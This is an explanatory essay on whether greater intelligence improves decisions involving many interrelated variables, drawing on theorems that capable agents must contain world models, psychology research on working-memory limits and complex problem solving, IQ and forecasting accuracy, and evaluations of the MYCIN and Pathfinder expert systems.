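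The proof uses the point at which the agent switches from one decision to another. Suppose a thirsty crop earns 10 without a ban and 0 with one, while a hardy crop earns 6 either way. The farmer should plant the thirsty crop if the chance of a ban is below 40%. An observer tells her that someone will drain the reservoir with probability *q* and otherwise fill it, and finds that she switches to the hardy crop when *q* reaches 0.444. If a full reservoir never leads to a ban, the chance of a ban is *q* times the probability that a low reservoir leads to one. Since the chance of a ban is 40% when she switches, that probability must be 0.4/0.444, or about 0.9. The observer can work out the other probabilities from other combinations of interventions.

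Richens and Everitt also consider agents whose expected utility falls short of the best possible by at most δ. These agents' decisions determine an approximate causal model. It may omit weak causal links, and its errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small. Conversely, anyone with a causal model that has small errors can find decisions that lose little expected utility, with the loss roughly proportional to the errors.

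Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where patients have received a treatment she isn't used to. To judge their risks well without trial and error, she has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how those diseases cause symptoms. But the theorem assumes competence under changes to every variable in the environment, which is more than most doctors need. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent facing a smaller set of changes can manage with less complete causal knowledge. The theorem is also restricted to decisions that don't affect the environment, but this matters less because, according to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result in 2025 to sequences of decisions that do.

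### Pursuing many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) asked what an agent needs in order to achieve many different goals when conditions stay the same. Their environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in. Each action leads to the possible next states with fixed probabilities, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. A world model is an estimate of all these transition probabilities. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences, and its depth *n* is the number of sub-goals in the longest one. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if its chance of achieving each goal up to depth *n* is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

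From such an agent's choices alone, an observer can estimate any transition probability *P* with an error of at most

√[ 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

The bound is loosest when *P* is 0.5, where it gives these maximum errors:

| Failure rate δ | *n* = 11 | *n* = 101 | *n* = 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.07 |

An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals of depth 1,001 must have as accurate a model as one that performs perfectly on goals of depth 101.

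To extract the model, the observer offers the agent either-or goals. Suppose an old pump starts with probability 0.7 at each attempt, and the agent will make ten attempts. It can succeed by pressing a green button first and then getting at most *k* starts, or by pressing a red button first and then getting more than *k*. Red is better when *k* is 6, with a 65% chance of success, and green is better when *k* is 7, with a 62% chance. As *k* rises from 0 to 10, a perfect agent therefore switches from red to green at 7, and the observer estimates the probability as 7/10 without watching the pump. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 may choose the worse button if that button's chance of success is at least half that of the better one. Such an agent might switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate lies between 0.6 and 0.8.

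The theorem does not apply to agents that look only one step ahead. To reach a certain state on the next step, an agent needs to know which action is most likely to lead there, but not how likely that action is to succeed. Richens and colleagues prove that even when such an agent is optimal, its choices do not narrow down the transition probabilities at all.

The method was also tested on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee didn't apply to them. The extracted models still had low average errors, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* as the agents mastered deeper goals.

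Richens and colleagues conclude that any general agent must learn a model. This contradicts Brooks on what such an agent must know, but not necessarily on how it works, because they prove only that the agent's behaviour contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan. Their theorem also covers only the probabilities of moving from one complete state to the next, which are usually consistent with either direction of causation between two variables within a state. An agent therefore needs strictly more knowledge to adapt to a changed environment than to pursue new goals in the old one.

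### How much of the model is necessary

In 2026 several researchers relaxed these assumptions, and some found that much less than a full model is enough. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, provided their failure rate is below 0.5, and to agents that cannot see the state directly. Cifuentes admits that the second extension is odd, because even an agent that sees nothing has to know the transition probabilities. Its goals still refer to the true states, so it needs the probabilities to choose its first action, after which it can move at random. If its goals refer only to what it observes, and every state looks the same, it needs no model.

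In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) assumed good performance on average rather than on every goal, and calculated how much worse an agent does if its memory merges situations that call for different actions. Suppose the farmer writes the same note after two equally common kinds of winter, but the chance of a ban is 90% after one and 10% after the other. If she uses that note to bet on whether there will be a ban, she wins half the time, but she could win 90% of the time if her notes distinguished the two kinds of winter.

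But Nayebi describes pairs of environments whose probabilities differ, even though the best choice on every even-money bet is the same in both. To bet perfectly in either environment, an agent has to know which result is more likely, but not by how much, like the farmer who always faces a premium of 50. Bets at many different odds do reveal the probabilities. Nayebi concludes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions "that are never tested by the goals".

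Whether optimal actions reveal a model of the system also depends on the type of reward. Batra (2026), in *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, considers an observer who knows the optimal actions for every reward of a given type. The observer can usually recover the transition probabilities if rewards depend on which state comes next, but not if they depend only on the current state and action.

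Acting optimally for a single goal requires even less information about the environment. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) shows that an optimal policy for one reward function contains log₂ *m* bits of information about the environment for each state, where *m* is the number of actions. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits in total, while a complete model of the same environment can have 1,900 independent probabilities.

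In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) question whether any realistic agent meets the 2025 theorem's standard for goals of every depth. An agent with 99% of the best possible chance of completing a step has less than 1% of the best possible chance of completing it 500 times in a row. They prove that, for any failure rate below 1, an imperfect agent whose action depends only on its goal and the current state will exceed that rate on some sufficiently deep goal. They therefore assess the agent's model one transition at a time, using goals that depend on that transition alone. For instance, an agent shopping online may succeed even if its model of the site is wrong about everything except logging in, picking the right version of a product and submitting the order.

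A partial model of a system can work better than a full one. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on tabletop robotics tasks. The partial models, which covered only states and actions relevant to what the user wanted, left fewer branches to search and achieved higher rewards.

### From a model back to better decisions

The necessity theorems show that good decisions require a model of the system, but they don't imply that a decider who enlarges its model will decide better. Richens and Everitt's converse comes closest to implying this, but it assumes the model is accurate and doesn't account for how long it takes to find the best decision.

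If the farmer choosing between the thirsty and hardy crops faces a 28% chance of a ban, the thirsty crop earns 7.2 on average and the hardy one 6. She adds local elections to her model because she believes they raise the chance of a ban to 50%, so she plants the hardy crop in election years. If elections have no effect, she loses 1.2 on average each time. If they raise the chance only to 35%, a correct model that includes them still leads her to plant the thirsty crop. She gains from including elections only if they raise the chance above 40%.

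Whether she can ignore a dependency also depends on what else she will have to decide. If the hardy crop's earnings rise to 7, she should switch to it once the chance of a ban exceeds 30%, so the difference between 28% and 35% starts to matter. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) likewise holds that a model only needs to capture the properties relevant to its purpose. A model that serves many purposes has to capture more, so the theorems best support the case for greater intelligence when one mind has to handle many tasks and changing conditions. A specialist who repeats one decision may need only a short rule.

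Supporters can draw a minimum requirement from the theorems. A decider that can't hold the distinctions its tasks demand, in memory or on paper, must do worse on some of those tasks, however well it reasons with the distinctions it can hold. A mind with greater capacity has an advantage over any mind below that minimum, but the theorems don't show any further benefit for one that already meets it. They also don't establish whether a decider can learn the model. Richens and colleagues point out that where learning the dynamics is infeasible, no agent can guarantee success at goals that take many steps.

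## How many variables people can handle, and whether higher intelligence helps

Psychologists have measured how many interrelated variables a person can hold in mind at once, and the result is close to Klein's rule of thumb of three moving parts. In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Graeme Halford, Rosemary Baker and colleagues showed graphs of interactions between invented variables to 30 academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science. The participants had experience with this kind of data, so they were probably better at the task than most people.

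### Interactions between interactions

The easiest problems involved two variables, like the farmer's seed and watering schedule. Switching to the new seed loses her 3 under the old schedule and gains her 7 under the new one, and the gap of 10 is the interaction between seed and schedule. Suppose this interaction is 10 on clay soil but only 4 on sandy soil. The difference of 6 is a three-way interaction between seed, schedule and soil. If that difference is 6 in warm years but 1 in cool years, the difference of 5 is a four-way interaction. Halford, quoted in the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), described the four-way case as "relations between relations between relations between pairs of bars".

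Each problem paired bar graphs with a written description that had gaps. Participants had to fill the gaps so that the description matched the graphs, then say how confident they were. Splitting the problem into parts helps little, because someone who studies only the bars for clay soil can find the interaction on clay but not whether it is larger or smaller on sand. The variables were unfamiliar, so participants couldn't rely on groupings they already knew.

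Participants were significantly slower and less accurate on four-way problems than on three-way ones, and they did no better than chance on five-way problems. After the harder problems they made comments such as "I kept losing information", according to *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a summary from the journal's publisher. Halford and colleagues concluded that people can process about four variables at once.

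One experiment with 30 people and one type of graph is a narrow basis for such a general limit, but research on working memory gives similar numbers. *The Magical Mystery Four* estimates that young adults' central memory store holds three to five meaningful items. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* reports that people recall about three groups of words when experimenters stop them from silently repeating the words, whether each group is a single word or a well-learned pair. These studies count the items people can store, whereas Halford's task required people to relate items to one another.

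The number of items that people can relate to one another grows with age. *Genetic Basis of a Cognitive Complexity Metric* puts it at two for most two-year-olds, three for most five-year-olds and four for young adults. Adults can do vastly more than toddlers with a capacity only two items larger, which could support the claim that greater intelligence improves decisions. But adults also know vastly more, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to capacity.

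### How people get around the limit

*Relational knowledge* (Halford, Wilson and Phillips, 2010) describes two ways people handle problems that are too complex to take in at once. One is segmentation, or breaking the problem into smaller parts and working through them in turn. This works well when the variables interact mainly within small groups, as in Simon's near-decomposable systems. The other is chunking, or treating several things as one. A baker who reads "cream butter, sugar and egg together" thinks of the three ingredients as a single step.

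Chunking variables hides the relationships between them, which a person sometimes needs to know. *Planning Following Stroke* gives the example of speed, which relates three variables because it is distance divided by time. A driver can reduce it to one variable by reading the position of a pointer on a dial. The pointer shows the current speed, but not how the speed would change if the same distance took longer.

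The farmer can chunk her two settings into "the old way" and "the new way". She can then easily compare their profits, 5 and 9, and she avoids getting stuck the way people do when they change one setting at a time. But if a watering ban forces her back to the old schedule after she has bought the new seed, neither chunk covers that combination. To find out that its profit is only 2, she has to think about seed and schedule separately again.

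Writing things down can remove the limit for some purposes. For example, a person with pencil and paper can calculate a four-way interaction from the 16 profits that four on-off settings produce. They add the profits for which an even number of settings are new and subtract the others, which never involves more than two numbers at a time. They may still have no intuitive grasp of the result, but they can use it to choose.

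The limit therefore matters most when a problem is unfamiliar, doesn't split into parts and leaves no time for notes. Halford's example is coordinating firefighting. He warns that overloaded workers may oversimplify the task without realizing it, and so make the wrong decision. A mind that could relate ten variables at once would have an advantage there. Its advantage over a person with paper or a computer would be smaller in slower decisions, but Halford's experiment can't show by how much.

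### Shirt factories and small towns

Psychologists study slower decisions with microworlds, which are computer simulations of systems with many linked variables. They call the activity complex problem solving. Schoppek and Fischer (2015), in *Complex problem solving*, list five features of such problems that researchers in the field agree on:

- **Complexity.** There are relatively many variables.
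- **Interrelatedness.** The variables are linked, so each action has several consequences, including side effects.
- **Intransparency.** The solver can't see exactly how the variables influence each other.
- **Dynamics.** The situation changes over time, sometimes without anyone doing anything.
- **Conflicting goals.** The solver has several aims, and serving one may harm another.

Interrelatedness in this sense only requires links between variables. The effects of two actions may still simply add up, with no interaction between them.

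The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner was a pioneer of this research. In one early microworld, participants acted as mayor of a small town. In another, Dörner's Tailorshop, they managed a shirt factory. In *Impact of Cognitive Abilities and Prior Knowledge on Complex Problem Solving Performance*, Süß and Kretzschmar (2018) used a version of the Tailorshop with 27 variables. The player sets ten of them each month and the program calculates the other 17. Wages affect the workers' motivation, for example, and motivation affects how many shirts they make.

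Dörner and other early researchers found that intelligence test scores barely predicted how well people managed these systems. They argued that test questions are too small, static and well defined to resemble real problems, and proposed that success in complex systems depends on a separate ability, which they called operative intelligence. If they were right, people with higher test scores have little advantage in decisions that involve many interrelated variables, where greater intelligence is supposed to help.

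Later studies did find a connection. Süß and Kretzschmar give several reasons why the early ones could have missed it. Participants usually played only once, so luck strongly influenced their results. Researchers often used a general intelligence score, which includes abilities that hardly matter in a shirt factory, such as memorising lists. And where the goals were vague, as they are for a mayor, the researcher's measure of success might not have matched the player's goal. For example, a player who cares about employment will look incompetent if the program counts only money.

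The first two reasons can be checked against Süß and Kretzschmar's own data from the shirt factory. Success over two runs had a correlation of 0.22 with general intelligence and 0.34 with reasoning ability, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. With a single run, the figure for general intelligence would have been about 0.20. With 30 participants, a correlation must be about 0.36 to be statistically significant, so a study of that size would usually have reported no connection.

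### What later studies found

Süß and Kretzschmar report that a 2015 meta-analysis by Matthias Stadler and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.43 between general intelligence and performance in complex problem solving, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.37 to 0.49. For reasoning ability, the average correlation was 0.47.

Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in performance that is associated with variation in intelligence, about 18%. If both measures follow bell curves, the more intelligent of two randomly chosen people would do better about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if intelligence and performance were unrelated.

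A modest correlation doesn't necessarily mean that intelligence is a minor cause. Schoppek and Fischer illustrate this with a simulation in which each person has to complete four mental processes. Motivation determines the chance of starting each process, intelligence determines the chance of completing it once started, and the rest is luck. Even so, motivation and intelligence together explained an average of only 17% of the variation in performance across 1,000 samples of 500 people. Luck accounts for much of the result of a single test, but it largely averages out over many decisions.

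Süß and Kretzschmar looked more closely at which abilities matter. In their first study, in 1990, 137 Berlin high-school students managed the shirt factory for two separate simulated years and were scored on their total assets. Before starting, they took a long intelligence test and tests of their knowledge of general economics and of how the simulated factory worked. Questions on the factory test included, for example, whether shirt prices rise and fall by chance, which they don't. Students also had to draw arrows between variables that affected each other.

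In the second study, 152 university students ran a simulated forestry company with 85 variables for 50 simulated months. The designers had given the trees, pests and fertilisers made-up names so that knowledge of real forestry would be of little use. These are the correlations with success:

| | Shirt factory | Forestry company |
|---|---|---|
| General intelligence | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| Reasoning | 0.34 | 0.34 |
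| Working memory | not tested | 0.32 |
| General knowledge of economics or forestry | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Knowledge of the simulation itself | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Knowledge of the simulation was the best predictor in both studies. But students in the forestry study took the knowledge test after playing, so some may have scored well because they had learned from managing the company successfully.

In the shirt-factory study, reasoning may have helped through what students already knew. Students who reasoned well tended to know more about how the factory worked before they took charge of it, and those who knew more ended up richer. When Süß and Kretzschmar put reasoning and prior knowledge into the same statistical model, knowledge of the simulation had a weight of 0.40 and knowledge of general economics 0.22. The direct weight of reasoning was 0.12, which is too small to distinguish from zero with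 137 students.

Süß and Kretzschmar offer two explanations. Good reasoners may have learned more economics over the years, or they may be better at working out from general knowledge how an unfamiliar factory is likely to behave. Research on real jobs also finds that intelligence improves performance almost entirely through knowledge of the task. Süß and Kretzschmar's model can't prove that this happened in the factory, because they assumed the direction of each effect. They had also given two of three randomly chosen groups extra opportunities to learn about the simulation, so some differences in knowledge were not due to ability.

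If this account is right, intelligence helps people mainly by letting them learn how the variables affect each other, which is the second of the five premises behind the claim. The account gives less support to the idea that intelligent people decide better because they can keep more variables in mind while choosing.

Working memory would be a more direct measure of how much people can keep in mind, and it predicted success in the forestry company. But when Süß and Kretzschmar added working memory to students' reasoning scores, it explained only about 2% more of the variation in success, which was not statistically significant. Adding reasoning to working memory also explained only about 2% more. Earlier studies had mixed results. In one, working memory predicted success beyond intelligence, and in another it was the only predictor when the researchers also included reasoning about figures.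 In a third, it added nothing to reasoning.

Such results are hard to interpret because people with a large working memory also tend to reason well. Halford, Wilson and Phillips say that working memory accounts for about half of the variation in fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems. *The Impact of Symmetry* gives half as the upper end of what studies have found, and cites a meta-analysis with an average correlation of 0.47 between working memory and reasoning, which implies that they share about 22% of their variation. The two abilities overlap so much that small differences in the tests can change which one seems to matter.

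The number of variables didn't make an obvious difference either. Reasoning had the same correlation with success in a simulation with 27 variables as in one with 85. But the larger simulation was of a company, and its 85 variables were spread over five independent forests. Players could think about one forest at a time, so the total overstates how many variables they had to consider together.

### Whether small linear systems measure the same ability

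In Stadler's meta-analysis, general intelligence correlated most strongly with performance in the smallest systems, with an average correlation of 0.58, compared with 0.34 in large, realistic simulations such as the Tailorshop. At first sight, this contradicts the claim that intelligence matters more as the number of interrelated variables grows.

The best-known test of this kind is MicroDYN. Each of its systems usually has three inputs and three outputs and takes about five minutes. Participants first change the inputs freely to see what happens, and draw arrows to show which inputs affect which outputs. They then see the correct diagram and have four steps to bring the outputs to given target values. Each person works through several systems, which makes the overall score reliable. Background knowledge doesn't help, because the systems are invented.

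Its systems are also linear, which means the effects of the inputs add up. Suppose a greenhouse has three dials, and turning the first up by one unit makes the plants 2 centimetres taller. In a linear system, it does so wherever the other two dials are set. Someone who changes one dial at a time can therefore discover all the effects in three trials, plus one with the dials left alone if the plants also grow by themselves. In the farmer's case, the same strategy produces a forecast of −1 for a combination that earns 9.

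Some of the tests on which intelligence best predicts success have no interactions between the inputs. Their results are good evidence that intelligent people discover simple causal links more quickly, but poor evidence about decisions in which each variable changes the effects of others.

Psychologists disagree about whether MicroDYN measures complex problem solving. Joachim Funke, a leading researcher in the field, argued in 2014 that controlling a tiny system involves a different kind of causal thinking from controlling a large, realistic one, and that researchers need both kinds of system. Samuel Greiff and Romain Martin replied that research with large microworlds had failed to show that complex problem solving is a measurable psychological attribute. In support of MicroDYN, a typical study finds that it explains 5% of the variation in school grades beyond what fluid intelligence explains.

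Schoppek and Fischer side mostly with Funke. They point out that most MicroDYN systems have no side effects between outputs, and therefore no conflicting goals. In one 2010 study, none of the systems changed by itself, while in two later studies 64% and 42% did. Even then, four steps are too few for such changes to have their full effect. They also doubt that school grades are a good standard, because grades depend on many things besides problem solving. They would keep MicroDYN as a measure of some of the skills involved, such as testing one cause at a time, and add tests for others, such as reducing an overwhelming amount of information to what matters.

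Results from large microworlds give some support to both sides. Süß and Kretzschmar report a study that used three of them (a power plant, the Tailorshop and Learn!), in which people's results in one correlated only 0.22 to 0.38 with their results in another. Much of what makes someone good at running the power plant evidently doesn't carry over to the Tailorshop, which simulates a shirt factory. This fits Schoppek and Fischer's view that complex problem solving isn't a single ability. But intelligence, creativity and reasoning explained almost all of what performance in the three simulations had in common. Süß and Kretzschmar conclude that there is no good evidence for a separate ability of the sort Dörner proposed.

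Microworlds may still measure something that intelligence tests don't. Another study used two microworlds and intelligence tests to predict how well police officers did their jobs over 20 months. Together the measures explained about 25% of the variation in performance. Intelligence contributed 7.3% that no other measure explained, microworld results contributed 3.9%, and what the officers had learned about the simulated systems contributed 3.0%.

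Both sides agree that people who reason better tend to do better in these systems. The meta-analysis cannot show how this advantage changes as more variables interact, because small and large systems also differ in reliability, length and the value of background knowledge. An experiment could test this by keeping those factors the same and varying only the number of interacting variables. But it would still compare people with similar capacities, so it could not show how well a mind would do if it could relate 50 variables at once.

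### Intelligence and forecasts of a single quantity

People need to judge how likely a system's possible outcomes are even when they don't control it. Chris Dawson, an economist at the University of Bath, studied this skill in *IQ, Genes, and Miscalibrated Expectations* (2025). He used data from 3,946 people in a nationally representative English survey of over-50s. In up to nine interviews between 2002 and 2019, they estimated their chance of living to a certain age, such as 75 or 85. Dawson compared their answers with official life tables, allowing for differences in health, lifestyle and genetic longevity. He measured IQ with memory, number and word tasks.

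The lifespan estimates were off by about 18 percentage points on average. People with higher IQs made smaller errors, both optimistic and pessimistic, and their answers varied less from one interview to the next. *People with higher intelligence make more accurate predictions about their lifespan* (Dolan, 2025) reports that errors were nearly 20% smaller for each additional standard deviation of IQ, or about 15 points. *New IQ research shows why smarter people make better decisions* (University of Bath, 2025) reports that the errors of the 2.5% of people with the lowest IQs were more than twice as large as those of the 2.5% with the highest.

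These figures match Dawson's genetic estimates, which are larger than those based directly on test scores. He used genetic variants linked to IQ as a natural experiment, because chance determines which of their parents' variants people inherit. This rules out many other explanations, such as a wealthy upbringing that improves both test scores and forecasts, but only if the variants affect forecasts solely through IQ. In his checks on the main results, forecast errors were about 18% smaller for each additional standard deviation of IQ when estimated by the genetic method. Over four standard deviations, roughly the distance between the two extreme groups, that compounds to a twofold difference. When estimated directly from test scores, the reduction was about 6% to 14%, and at 10% the difference between the groups would be only about one and a half times. The true effect may be larger than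 the test-score estimates, since any test measures intelligence imperfectly.

*IQ, Expectations, and Choice* similarly found that errors in forecasting inflation fell steadily as IQ rose in a large, representative sample of men, and that education and income didn't explain the result. Dawson says he has no evidence about tasks that don't involve life expectancy, but he sees no reason to expect a different result.

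More accurate probability estimates can lead to better decisions, but only if people act on them. According to Dolan, early results from Dawson and his student Yuyuan Wang suggest that people with high IQs invest more for retirement if they expect to live longer, while people with low IQs show no such pattern.

Respondents can estimate their life expectancy well just by knowing how long people of their age and sex usually live, so a good estimate doesn't show that they understand the many interrelated variables it depends on, such as smoking, illness and income. They don't have to predict the effect of changing two habits at once, or choose the best combination of changes. Someone who forecasts single quantities well may still make such choices badly, because they also require knowing how the changes interact.

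## What expert systems showed

From the 1970s on, researchers built medical expert systems that stored hundreds or thousands of pieces of specialist knowledge, and some of them did as well as specialists. These programs seem to be a good test of the claim that greater intelligence improves decisions when many variables are interrelated, because a program can hold far more than the three to five items that fit in a person's working memory. However, a program can store many facts without representing how they affect one another, so its success supports the claim only if representing those dependencies improves its decisions.

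### How MYCIN reached its advice

The best-known early expert system is MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford developed in the 1970s to advise doctors on treating meningitis and blood infections. Doctors often have to start treatment before the laboratory has identified the organism responsible. They must judge which organisms are likely and choose drugs that work against them, without giving more drugs than necessary.

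In *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, William van Melle describes how the program stored its knowledge as about 500 rules. Under one rule, if an organism is Gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped and anaerobic (able to grow without oxygen), there is suggestive evidence that it is *Bacteroides*. The rule has a certainty factor of 0.6, on a scale from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true).

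The program works backwards from the question it has to answer:

1. It starts with a goal, such as identifying the organism, and retrieves every rule whose conclusion bears on that goal.
2. It checks each rule's conditions. If one of them is still unknown, finding it out becomes a new goal with its own rules.
3. If no rule supplies the missing fact, the program puts a question to the doctor. If the doctor doesn't know either, it skips the rule.
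4. It multiplies the rule's certainty factor by the certainty of its least certain condition, and combines the result with any other evidence for the same conclusion.
5. Once it has a list of likely organisms, it selects drugs that cover them.

If two rules support the same conclusion with factors *x* and *y*, the combined factor is *x* + *y* − *xy*. Factors of 0.6 and 0.5, for example, combine to 0.8. In van Melle's sample consultation, a 55-year-old man has a Gram-negative rod in his blood. After about 50 questions, the program lists four possible organisms and recommends gentamicin, a single drug that covers all four.

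Some of MYCIN's rules captured interactions between variables. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* gives a rule that excludes five antibiotics if the patient has meningitis, because whether those drugs are suitable depends on where the infection is. A rule with several conditions could express an interaction among them, but MYCIN had no comparable way to express how the evidence from one rule depended on the evidence from another.

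### Ten cases of meningitis

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, first published by Yu, Fagan and colleagues in 1979, compared the program with doctors. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods picked ten patients with meningitis from a county hospital's records. The cases were hard to diagnose and included tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial infections.

Eight people at Stanford read a summary of each case and prescribed treatment. They were five faculty specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow, a resident (a doctor in specialist training) and a medical student. They could use any reference book and take as long as they liked. MYCIN worked from the same summaries. The treatment the hospital's own doctors had given counted as a ninth human prescription for each case.

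Eight meningitis specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that a computer had taken part. Each specialist counted a prescription as acceptable if it was equivalent to their own or a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases acceptable to most evaluators | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable organism |
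|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 42.5% to 62.5% | 3 to 5 | 0 or 1 |
| Research fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Hospital's own doctors | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN received 52 acceptable ratings out of 80, and the best faculty specialist received 50. With only ten cases, the difference is too small to show that MYCIN was better, but the program was clearly in the specialists' range. The hospital's doctors also covered every treatable organism, but they tended to prescribe several drugs where one or none would have been enough.

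The ratings partly reflect disagreement among the evaluators. In one case, MYCIN prescribed penicillin, as four of the evaluators did. The other four wanted to add a second drug until the laboratory had identified the organism, and they rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable.

Yu and colleagues attribute the program's performance mostly to its stored knowledge and how systematically it applied that knowledge. Its rules on meningitis were more comprehensive than most doctors' knowledge and included recommendations too recent for any textbook. It never overlooked a rare disease, and in one case it picked up a subtle clue to tuberculosis, a headache that had lasted a week before the patient came to hospital. Yu and colleagues also mention that the rules interpreted test results in light of the patient's circumstances, the only one of their explanations that involves interaction between variables.

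### Counting the same evidence twice

MYCIN's formula for combining evidence ignores many dependencies. In *The Certainty-Factor Model*, David Heckerman illustrates this with news of the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear disaster. Suppose that radio, television and newspapers all report thousands of deaths, and that each report supports the claim with a certainty factor of 0.5. The formula combines the three into 0.875, even if they all came from the same source. In that case, the second and third reports would add nothing, and the factor should stay at 0.5.

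The formula also fails when one effect has several possible causes. In another of Heckerman's examples, a neighbour phones Mr Holmes to say that his burglar alarm is ringing, and Holmes suspects a burglary. He then hears on the radio about an earthquake, which can also set off the alarm. He is now more confident that the alarm rang but thinks a burglary is less likely. The rule "if the alarm rang, there was a burglary" can't reproduce this, because it makes a burglary more likely whenever the alarm becomes more likely, whatever the reason. Holmes could write a separate rule for every combination of evidence, but ten yes-or-no observations would require 1,024 rules.

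In *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* (1976), Barclay Adams showed that much of MYCIN's method is equivalent to ordinary probability theory with an added assumption of independence. Heckerman, in *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985), identified the assumptions the method needs and concluded that they rarely hold in practice.

Yet the flaw did little harm in MYCIN's own field. Buchanan and Shortliffe, in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, report an experiment in which William Clancey and Greg Cooper reran the ten meningitis cases with cruder certainty factors. Rounding every positive factor to 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1 changed the recommended treatment in one case. Rounding to 0, ½ or 1 changed the list of suspected organisms in nine cases but the treatment in only three.

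Many of MYCIN's conclusions came from a single rule, so the formula often had nothing to combine. One drug also tends to work against many organisms, so a wrong list of organisms could still lead to the right treatment. The farmer's decision is similar when her profits are 5, 6, 6 and 9, because she loses nothing by ignoring the interaction.

MYCIN's success therefore suggests that a large store of expert knowledge, applied without lapses of memory, can make up for a crude method of reasoning. It is only weak evidence that tracking dependencies improves decisions.

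### Pathfinder with and without dependencies

A direct test would compare two versions of one program, only one of which represents dependencies among variables. *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* (Heckerman and Nathwani, 1991) reports something close to this. Pathfinder helps pathologists diagnose more than 60 diseases from lymph-node tissue. A pathologist enters the features she sees under the microscope, and the program calculates the probability of each disease and suggests what to look for next.

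Pathfinder 1 treats the features as conditionally independent given the disease. This is inaccurate because some features tend to occur together in certain diseases. Pathfinder 2 represents these dependencies in a belief network.

One of their examples, a disease called necrotizing lymphadenitis, shows what can go wrong. In one subtype, Kikuchi's, the tissue may lack dead areas and never contains many plasma cells, a type of immune cell. In the other subtype, the tissue always has dead areas and sometimes contains many plasma cells. A sample with many plasma cells and no dead areas therefore can't come from either subtype.

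Suppose that the two subtypes are equally common, that half of the Kikuchi's samples lack dead areas, and that half of the samples of the other subtype have many plasma cells. Across the whole disease, a quarter of samples then lack dead areas and a quarter have many plasma cells. A program that treats these features as independent multiplies the two fractions and gives a 1 in 16 chance of finding both in one sample, even though they never occur together. Heckerman and Nathwani solved this by listing the subtypes as separate diseases. The two features are independent within each subtype, so the program did not have to account for a dependency between them.

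For the test, a community pathologist entered the features she saw in 53 cases. Bharat Nathwani, the specialist who had supplied Pathfinder's knowledge, then rated how well each version's probabilities matched his own beliefs, without knowing which version had produced them.

| | Pathfinder 1 (independent features) | Pathfinder 2 (dependencies) |
|---|---|---|
| Building time | 48 hours | 85 hours |
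| Probabilities in the program | 16,620 | 74,854 |
| Probabilities the specialist had to supply | 16,620 | 13,736 |
| Average rating, from 0 to 10 | 7.99 | 8.94 |
| Cases with the same diagnosis as the specialist | 47 of 53 | 50 of 53 |
| Average loss to the patient, in micromorts | 340 | 16 |

If the version had no effect on the ratings, a difference at least this extreme would occur by chance about seven times in a thousand (p = 0.007).

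Ratings don't show how much an error matters to a patient. A patient with a viral infection who is misdiagnosed with cat-scratch disease takes unnecessary antibiotics for a few weeks. If a doctor mistakes Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, for glandular fever, the patient may die. Heckerman and Nathwani therefore measured losses in micromorts, each equal to a one-in-a-million chance of death. Nathwani imagined having each disease and receiving a particular diagnosis, and stated what risk of immediate, painless death he would accept to be healthy again. For minor harms, he stated how much he would pay to avoid them, and they converted the amount to micromorts at $20 each.

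The loss in each case is the difference in expected utility between the program's diagnosis and the specialist's. Nearly all of the total loss came from a few errors. Pathfinder 1 disagreed with the specialist in six cases, with an average loss of about 3,000 micromorts, and Pathfinder 2 disagreed in three, with an average loss of about 280. Because there were so few errors, the difference in losses reached a significance level of only 0.08. If the difference is real, it is worth about $6,000 per case at Nathwani's rate, and the extra building time would pay for itself after three cases.

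Heckerman and Nathwani also examined why the ratings differed by more than 1.5 points in some cases. Pathfinder 2 was better in 12 of these cases and Pathfinder 1 in three. Representing dependencies helped in eight of the 12. In three of those eight, it helped directly because the pathologist had reported features that depended on each other, and in the other five because the specialist had supplied better probabilities.

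For Pathfinder 1, the expert estimated how often a certain part of large cells has each colour in each disease. For Pathfinder 2, he first estimated how common each type of large cell is, and then how often each type has each colour, so he did not have to average over the types in his head. Breaking a problem into parts often makes up for the limits of human judgment in this way.

The versions differed in other ways too, which confounded the comparison. Nathwani had learned more about lymph nodes since building Pathfinder 1, which contributed to the improvement in two cases, and a new method for entering probabilities contributed in four. The standard of accuracy was his own judgment of the same list of features, so the test could show at most that the program matched him.

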